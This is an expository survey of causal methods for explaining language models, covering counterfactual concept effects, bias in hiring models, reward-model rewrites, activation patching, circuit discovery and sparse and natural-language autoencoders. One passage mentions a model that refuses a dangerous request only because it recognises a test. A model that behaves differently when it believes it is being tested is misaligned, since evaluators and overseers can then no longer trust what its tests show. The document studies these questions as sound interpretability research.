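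A rejected applicant is likely to ask this question, which is a good argument for defining explanation as a causal effect. The definition also separates what a model uses from what it only encodes. A network's activations may reveal an applicant's gender even if gender has no influence on her score. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, argue that explanations of what a model encodes therefore tend to be correlational. They propose order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement, meaning that if an explanation ranks one concept above another, changing the first must have the larger effect. If an explanation ranks gender above experience but changing the experience moves the score more, the explanation is wrong about the model, even if it sounds plausible. The causal definition also specifies exactly which quantity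 to estimate, which surrogate models and attributions often do not.

### The causal concept effect

Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x. For a classifier this is a list of probabilities, such as those of "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended". The causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ].

The notation do(C = c′), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the concept to c′, which differs from selecting texts that already have that value. The individual causal concept effect concerns a single text x:

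ICaCE(x) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), ε ] − f(x),

where ε stands for everything else that went into the text, such as the writer's style and history.

These are what economists call average and individual treatment effects. The concept is the treatment, the model's output is the outcome, and the potential outcomes are the outputs for the two versions of a text.

As in the example of the application letters, an analyst who can run the model can observe both outputs, but only if she has both texts. She doesn't have the letter this applicant would have written as a man, supposing there is a definite fact about what it would say. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, call this a version of the fundamental problem of causal inference. The problem arises even though the network is deterministic.

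The analyst must also decide what else may change along with the concept. If the applicant had been a man, he might have had a different education. Education is then a mediator, meaning that gender influences it and it influences the text. Letting mediators change gives the total effect of gender, and holding them fixed gives the direct effect. Confounders stay fixed in both cases. An employer who suspects the model of bias usually wants the direct effect, while a sociologist studying why women receive lower scores may want the total effect.

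### Three ways to estimate it

The most obvious method is to ask another language model to rewrite the text. Gat and colleagues tell it to change one concept, for instance by making a rude waiter friendly, and list the confounders it must leave unchanged. The difference between the explained model's outputs for the two versions estimates the individual effect, and the average over many texts estimates the causal concept effect.

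In matching, the analyst searches a pool of existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. Economists often use the same method when they compare each trained worker with an untrained one of similar age and education. The analyst usually averages over several close matches. She can measure resemblance by predicting all the concepts in each text with a small classifier, or by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents whole texts. According to Gat and colleagues, matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

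Concept erasure changes the model's activations instead of the text. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, projects the activations so that no linear rule can recover the concept from them, while changing them as little as possible. The resulting change in the output is the estimated effect of the concept. This method requires access to the network's activations, and it only makes sense for concepts that can be absent. It suits a concept like headache, which a patient may not have, but not gender, because erasing gender from the activations for a woman's letter does not produce the activations for a man's.

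Wu and colleagues use a surrogate to estimate causal effects. They train a second network to reproduce the original model's outputs on both ordinary and edited texts, and then use it to predict how a change to a text would affect the original model's output.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To compare these methods, researchers need texts for which they know the effects. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit changed what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and as little else as possible. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Other workers checked the edits and rated each text from one to five stars.

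The table gives the average effect, in stars, of changing one aspect from negative to positive. The second column shows the effect on people's ratings, and the third shows the effect on the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained on some of the reviews.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
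| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but service has a 45% larger effect on BERT's output than on people's ratings. A faithful explanation of BERT has to report the effect as 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes how people rate restaurants.

They then tested how well several explanation methods predicted the individual effects without seeing the edited reviews. The baseline was a crude form of matching that picks any review with the right combination of aspects. Only two of the more elaborate methods reached the best score on any measure, and the baseline did best overall.

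A year later, Gat and colleagues found that rewriting did much better. The average error was 0.32 when they only told ChatGPT what to change and 0.30 when they also showed it three examples. The error was 0.58 for the crude baseline and 0.52 for the best matching method, which they had trained using ChatGPT's rewrites. Averaging over ten matches or rewrites reduced all the errors, but rewriting still had smaller errors than the other methods.

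### LIBERTy: counterfactual texts from equations

The edited reviews are people's guesses about what a reviewer would have written after a different evening. In January 2026, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the guesses with calculations. They wrote a structural causal model for each dataset, which is a set of equations that compute each concept from its causes plus a random noise term. In the dataset of job applications, education follows

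E = round( 0.4 × (R + A + G) + ε ),

limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). G is 0 for women and 1 for men, while R and A are number codes for race and age group.

For a white woman (R = 2) in the youngest age group (A = 0) with a noise term of 0.6, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To see what she would be like as a man, the program keeps the noise term at 0.6, sets G to 1 and calculates again. The result is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The new degree enters the equations for work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates, so these may change too.

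GPT-4o writes a personal statement from each of the two lists of concepts. Both times it receives the same outline and biographical details and always picks the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't contribute to the difference between the texts. The reference is therefore a total effect, which includes any changes that the edited concept causes in other concepts. In one published example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care.

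There are three datasets, with texts of about 310 to 350 words:

- interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work;
- posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza;
- personal statements for job applications, which it sorts into three levels of quality.

The equations only loosely resemble the real world. This matters little for comparing explanation methods, which have to explain how the model reacts to the texts, whether or not the texts reflect the real world. A more practical concern is that GPT-4o may not always have followed the lists. Human readers found 98% of the listed concepts in the interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 85% in the job applications.

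Toker and colleagues use two measures. The first, error distance, compares the estimated change in the output probabilities with the change that the generated pair of texts produces, and a score of zero means a perfect match. It averages the distance between the two lists of changes, the difference in their overall size, and a measure of the angle between them.

The second measure turns order-faithfulness into a score. It takes two changes to the same text, say to gender and to education, and checks for each possible answer whether the method correctly identifies which change raises that answer's probability more. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. If the true effects on "recommended" are 0.1 and 0.3, estimates of 0.4 and 0.9 are in the right order even though they are far too large.

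The table also shows Gat and colleagues' errors on the restaurant reviews. The two sets of errors come from different texts and models, so only the rankings are comparable.

| Method | Error, restaurant reviews | Error, LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness, LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
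| Matching on fine-tuned embeddings | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept erasure (medical posts only) | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Researchers get the fine-tuned embeddings by training a small network to predict the same label as the model they want to explain. On the restaurant reviews, matching with these embeddings was no better than picking a review at random, and both had an error of 0.66. On LIBERTy it was the best method, and rewriting fell from first place to behind every form of matching.

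### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues think the earlier test overstated how well rewriting works, because a language model edits a review much as a crowdworker does, especially if the text is short. On this account, the low error showed that ChatGPT edits like a person, but was only weak evidence that rewriting estimates causal effects accurately. In LIBERTy, both the references and the candidates for matching come from the process that generated the texts.

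This probably explains much of the fall in rewriting's rank. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did the rewriting, had information about which concepts were mediators but not the equations, so it could not infer that a man in this invented world would have a master's degree. If it turned a woman with a bachelor's degree into a man with a bachelor's degree, it would score badly here, although the text would be right for an employer interested in the direct effect. The rankings therefore reversed partly because the estimand changed. This account explains the rise of fine-tuned matching less well, because the matching candidates in the earlier test also came from the same source as the texts to be explained.

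The gap between matching and rewriting also depends on the model. Three of the five models were trained to predict the labels from LIBERTy's texts, and their average error is 0.27 for fine-tuned matching and 0.53 for rewriting. For the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, it is 0.44 and 0.58. Without the medical posts, the errors for these two are closer, at 0.44 and 0.48, though matching still orders the concepts better. For GPT-4o on job applications, rewriting has the lower error, 0.43 against 0.50. Most people who want an explanation use a general-purpose model without further training, so the evidence for preferring matching is weaker for the models they use.

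Matching has a much lower error whichever prompt is used. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that distinguishes mediators from confounders and describe it as the best of four, but in their results a prompt that lists all the concepts together had a slightly lower error (0.54 instead of 0.57).

Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations from approximate counterfactual texts are always order-faithful, while methods that ignore causality can fail to be. The proof assumes that the approximate texts produce, on average, the same outputs as true counterfactuals would. An order-faithfulness of 0.49 for LIBERTy's total effects suggests that rewrites often don't meet this condition.

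### Sensitivity to gender, race and age

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. For each pair, they add up the absolute changes in the output probabilities, and then they average these sums over all pairs. The "true effect" in the table is the same quantity calculated for the label that the equations assign. DeBERTa is a small model trained on LIBERTy's texts, whereas GPT-4o only received instructions.

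| Concept in job applications | DeBERTa | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Age | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Education | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Work experience | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Certificates | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o reacts less than DeBERTa to race, gender and age, even though it was prompted to use demographic information. Toker and colleagues believe this is because developers try to remove bias in the later stages of training. That may be right, but the results don't show lower sensitivity to demographic concepts in particular. Relative to the true effect, GPT-4o is about as insensitive to education as to gender, and even less sensitive to certificates. Llama-3.1 scores between 0.21 and 0.23 on all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, including department and seniority. And the nurses' race has a larger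 effect on GPT-4o than it has in the equations (0.72 against 0.48). A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that neither GPT-4o nor Llama-3.1 had been given the data in which these concepts predict the label.

A measure built from absolute changes also cannot show that a concept has no effect. GPT-4o writes each text from scratch, so many sentences differ slightly between the two versions, and any resulting change in the output counts as sensitivity. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the concept. When they changed only the patient's gender in questions from a medical exam, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. They argue that this rate must be compared with the effect of edits that preserve the meaning. Having made that comparison, they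 see no grounds for calling the model especially sensitive to gender on these questions. On short professional biographies, the same procedure found a small but clear gender bias.

Keeping the sign of each change helps because random changes in both directions then cancel in the average. Economists test human employers this way, using pairs of résumés that differ in a name suggesting race or gender and counting which one does better. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs per model for race. Only one model favoured names that suggest a white applicant, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured names suggesting a Black applicant tended to favour female names. The direction of the bias had reversed between older and newer models, which a measure of only how strongly a model reacts to race would not show.

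### Rewriting twice

Swapping one word can change a name but not the tone of a paragraph, which requires a rewrite. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to handle imperfect rewrites when studying reward models, networks that score a language model's responses and whose scores developers use to train it. When GPT-4o rewrites a response to change its tone, it also tends to correct the spelling, so the difference in reward between the original and the rewrite includes the reward for correct spelling.

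Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back to the original tone and compare the two rewrites with each other, since both have corrected spelling. Let W be 1 if response y has the attribute, and let Re(y, w) be the rewrite that sets the attribute to w. The estimate for one response is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if W = 1,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if W = 0,

where R is the reward. The average over all responses estimates the average treatment effect. Averaging only over responses with W = 1, or only over those with W = 0, gives the effect for that group, which may be quite different.

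Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone and 1 point for clean spelling, and the rewriter always fixes typos. The true effect of tone is 2 points.

| Original | Its reward | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, typos | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Negative, typos | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Positive, clean | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
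| Negative, clean | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the rewrite loses 2 points for its tone and gains 1 for its spelling, so the single-rewrite estimate of tone's effect is half the true value. The second rewrite restores the positive tone and keeps the clean spelling, so the difference between the two rewrites is 3 − 1 = 2, the correct effect. The single-rewrite errors in the first two rows have opposite signs, so they would cancel in a dataset where equal numbers of positive and negative texts have typos. If half the texts are positive and only those have typos, the single-rewrite average is 1.5 instead of 2.

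Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average, and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses, under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter fixed typos only when making a text positive, the text in the first row would go from 2 to 0 and then to 3, and the estimate would be 3 instead of 2. The second assumption is that the reward adds the contribution of the unwanted changes to that of everything else. If a positive tone added 2 points only in clean texts, its effect on a text with typos would be zero, but the estimate would still be 2, because both rewrites are clean.

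Testing the method requires an attribute with a known effect. One test used whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that do. One such review scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite. The single rewrite therefore gives the initial vowel an effect of −2, while the double rewrite gives 0. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos pushed both the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages further below zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Another test measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to whether a review is positive. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however strongly length and sentiment were correlated in the data.

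When applied to leading reward models, the method gives much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a comparison of averages does, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues say that much of the bias towards long answers, a common complaint about reward models, may be an artefact of comparing long answers with short ones that also differ in other ways. Developers designed one reward model to remove this bias, but it improved on its predecessor less than the comparison of averages suggests. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the results are only as reliable as the two assumptions.

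Some rewrites also make changes that a second rewrite cannot undo. One response in the data apologised and asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o, when told to make the response more positive, replaced the question with a description of the company TaskRabbit, and the second rewrite kept the description. The estimate for this response therefore measures the effect of tone in a text that has little to do with the original.

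Other papers handle unwanted changes differently. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, filters its rewrites with automatic checks. It proves that the checks need not catch every error, as long as the unwanted changes are small relative to the intended ones. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) vary a feature during text generation by changing the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into a few learned features). They find that simple comparisons are still substantially biased, because the text mixes that feature with other characteristics, and they correct for this with a regression adjustment.

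### From separate effects to a graph

Even a perfect estimate shows only how much a concept matters. Analysts can compare the effect with the reasons the model gives, but they cannot tell from the effect alone whether the model favors politeness itself or infers from it that the writer has a degree.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues try to recover how a model's concepts depend on each other in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026). The model proposes the concepts, such as headache and sensitivity to light in a diagnosis, and labels each text with them. It then rewrites the texts repeatedly, aiming to change one concept each time. The procedure rejects a rewrite if the intended concept didn't change, or if more than one or two others did. An algorithm uses the resulting texts to infer a graph that leads from the text through the concepts to the prediction.

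No one has a correct graph to compare these with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues check whether the concepts that point to a node predict it better than other concepts do, and find that they do. However, the labels come from asking the model which concepts it sees in a text. The model may compute something else when it is only making a diagnosis, and finding out requires looking at its activations.

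## Explanation as the mechanism inside the network

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One model might pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, and another might pick the name that has occurred only once. Both rules give the same answer for every sentence of this form, so the same surrogate would fit both models, and swapping the names would affect both the same way. The rules differ only when an extra sentence mentions Mary again, because then no name occurs just once.

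Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want an explanation to identify which internal parts do what. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone has tried, while the mechanism determines the output for every input. For safety, developers need to know whether a model refused a dangerous request only because it recognised a test, or would have refused whoever asked. The transcript is the same in both cases.

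### Activation patching

The field's basic experiment is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The analyst first runs it on a sentence x. She then runs it on a counterfactual sentence x′, for instance one with three unrelated names in place of Mary and the two Johns, and stores the activations. Finally she runs x again, but overwrites the activation of one component h, such as an attention head, with its stored value and lets the model recompute everything that follows. The effect of the component is

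m(x) − m(x; h ← h(x′)),

where m is usually the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 3.56, for example, makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

This is an individual treatment effect, and it depends on which counterfactual sentence is used. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, that replacing one name with a random one changes the task. The experiment then shows how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it produces the right name.

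Some researchers instead set the component to zero or to its average over many sentences. Zero is arbitrary, and the component may never take that value. The component does produce the value taken from another sentence, though possibly no text produces it together with the other activations in x.

Ordinary patching measures a total effect, since the change spreads through all later components. In path patching, the analyst measures a direct effect by replacing the activation only where it feeds into certain later components. The total and direct effects of an applicant's gender on her score differ in the same way.

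### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences generated from 15 templates.

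"Interpretability in the Wild" traces a circuit backwards from the output, finding at each step the attention heads that directly affect those already found. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Function in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record next to each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and pass on its earlier position |
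| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

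Separate experiments support most of these descriptions. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the circuit mostly passes on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching the early heads with activations from sentences where this position signal differed had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when the name differed but the position did not.

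Surprisingly, removing all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, compensated for the loss. Attribution had a similar problem with the two passages containing the same answer, since deleting either one alone had no effect.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and let F(C) be the same average for the circuit C when all heads outside C are set to average values.

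- **Faithfulness** here means that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. It was 0.46, and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for the right name.
- **Completeness** means that the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. This catches an explanation that finds only one of two redundant mechanisms. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09.
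- **Minimality** means that every head v is needed. For each one there should be a set K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. All heads passed, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Judging by faithfulness alone would also have favoured a worse explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, but it was much easier to show to be incomplete.

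The best evidence for the explanation is a prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, for instance that she had a good day, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. But GPT-2 still ranked "Mary" higher in most of the texts that repeated her name, so "pick the name that occurs once" isn't the whole rule. Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand what happens in these texts, and that people could have found them without knowing the circuit.

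Researchers have since recovered circuits for the same task with other methods, but they have also found that patching a direction within an activation can mislead. Lin and Liu list the assumptions that claims based on patching need. One is that a patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, an assumption that the backup name movers violate. The circuit is also now so well known that GPT-5 can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 lists the main heads and their functions. It credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, but it got the principal name movers right. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore just be remembering it.

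### Automatic circuit discovery and its scores

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so automatic methods score each connection in the network and keep the highest-scoring ones. Patching every connection separately would require a run for each, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

To compare such methods, Mueller and colleagues calculate the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit C retains:

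f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. The share is 0 if the circuit does no better than ∅ and 1 if it matches N. If we take m(∅) to be zero, the GPT-2 circuit's share is 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. A circuit that leaves out negative name movers can have a share above 1.

The share depends on how many connections the circuit may keep, so they average over all sizes, where Cₖ is the circuit with a proportion k of the connections:

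CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the method finds parts that help the model get the right answer. A CMD (circuit-model distance) near zero means the circuits behave like the model, including where some parts work against the right answer.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. The first three score columns below show CMD, where lower is better. ARC Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions. The last column comes from a small model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the names task. It gives the probability that a method scores a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it, so higher is better.

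| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| The same with integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
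| Filtering out connections with unstable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | – | – |

The almost perfect CMD scores for the names task are weak evidence about small circuits, which are the ones people might understand. Circuits with fewer than a tenth of the connections make up only a tenth of the range the CMD integrates over, so a method whose circuits retained nothing at 2% of the connections and everything from 5% onwards would still score about 0.03. The random score has a similar explanation. If a circuit retains nothing until it has half the connections and then improves steadily until it has all of them, its CMD is exactly 0.75.

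The methods rank differently on the planted circuit. Edge attribution patching with average values has one of the worst distances on GPT-2, but it finds the true connections better than two of the methods that score 0.03. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the distances come from tests with counterfactual values and from a different model. Still, no method exceeds 0.81, even though the planted circuit performs one of the simplest tasks in the benchmark.

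A combination of four methods achieved the best CPR on GPT-2's names task, 2.43. On average, the preference for the right name is more than twice as strong in its circuits as in GPT-2 itself. This is a good result for finding the parts that help, but not for explaining how strong GPT-2's own preference is and why.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but an explanation should also state what the network computes. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a framework for this, called causal abstraction, from 2021 onwards. The analyst writes down an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

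Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z. It might add x and y first, or y and z first, and the output would be the same for every input. An analyst suspects that some activations h hold the sum of x and y. She runs the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 7), then copies h from the source run into the base run. If her hypothesis is right, this changes the intermediate sum from 3 to 9, and the network should return 9 + 3 = 12. If h holds y + z instead, the network will return 1 + 12 = 13, which would refute her hypothesis.

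This is an interchange intervention. Its accuracy is the proportion of pairs of inputs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ].

The sum runs over the pairs of base input b and source input s in the dataset D. N is the network, A is the algorithm, and V is the variable that h is supposed to hold. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The choice of pairs affects the score. If half the pairs have the same value of x + y in both inputs, an unrelated set of activations that never affects the output will score at least 50%.

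Networks rarely store a variable in a few neurons (single numbers within an activation). Distributed alignment search therefore uses training examples to find the directions in the activations that make the network and the algorithm agree most often. Mueller and colleagues found this to be the best method for locating variables. In the 2025 competition, a team improved on it substantially with non-linear transformations of the activations. These transformations make the method more powerful, but a search that is flexible enough can find an algorithm even in a network with random parameters.

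Causal abstraction also requires the analyst to know which algorithm to look for. She may have a good idea of what algorithm a model might use for addition, but much less idea of what it might use to give medical advice.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts without such a hypothesis. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a small one-layer model, and researchers later applied the method to much larger models.

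In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the autoencoder turns an activation x into feature values f(x) and then back into an approximation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values to zero, so that each feature is either inactive or has a positive value. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

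‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)),

where S is a penalty on using many features. In the simplest version it is the sum of the feature values, just as in LASSO. The method thus resembles a regression that also has to invent its own variables. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features and uses about 43 of them for each activation.

Training doesn't require the features to make sense to people. A person or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active, proposes a label such as "Einstein", and checks whether the label predicts where the feature is active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld point out that this check can't distinguish what a feature represents from something correlated with it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

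If the features were the network's real units, a larger autoencoder should find the same ones or split them into finer versions. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the same activations of GPT-2. For each feature in the larger one, they looked for a feature in the smaller one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular). They found no counterpart for 657 features, or 43%. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller autoencoder has a similarity of only about 0.3. People usually quote a figure of about a third, which matches the 35% that Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask reported in an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024). They call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, so the exact share deserves little weight.

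However, the missing features do contain new information. When the researchers added them to the smaller autoencoder one at a time, 628 of the 657 reduced its error. Of the 879 features that had a counterpart, 598 increased the error because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same thing.

Training a larger autoencoder doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is lower when features are combined. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, each description needs only one, such as "blue square", so the penalty is lower. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It split the "Einstein" feature into features for science,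 famous people, Germany, space and words that start with a capital E, among others.

They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. The missing features show that small autoencoders are incomplete, and the Einstein example shows that large ones contain features that can be divided. So a claim that "the Einstein feature caused this answer" depends on which autoencoder is used, much as a regression coefficient depends on which other variables are in the equation.

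Autoencoders give fairly stable results once the analyst has chosen a size, but nothing in the network determines that size. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart. Lin and Liu's claim that the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation without canonical units therefore seems too strong.

Proponents can reply that an incomplete list of features may still be correct about the features it includes, and that interventions can test individual features. Šekrst and Geld describe the best-known example, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another, suggested that the model first activates "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" instead, the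 model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a replacement model trained to imitate Claude, but the new answer came from Claude itself, so the test could have failed. The result shows that Claude uses something like "Texas" as an intermediate step, whether or not that feature is a basic unit.

In a benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating known variables. Unlike distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders are trained without specifying which variable to find. This puts them at a disadvantage against that method, but not against neurons, which require no training.

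### Translating activations into text

Even good features leave people with thousands of labels to interpret. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary English. Their method uses two modified copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description z, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error, and the measure of success is

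FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. FVE stands for the fraction of variance explained and is the R² of the reconstruction. It was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

This measure does not require the description to be true. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, the reconstructor could learn the code and recover every activation. Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can contain enough information to single out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

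*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this objection on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by starting training with deliberately false descriptions. The resulting autoencoder had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. In the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Most of the FVE seems to come from the part of the description about the last word, since an autoencoder trained only on that part still reached 0.67.

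The autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 makes more accurate claims. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirming any finding by another method.

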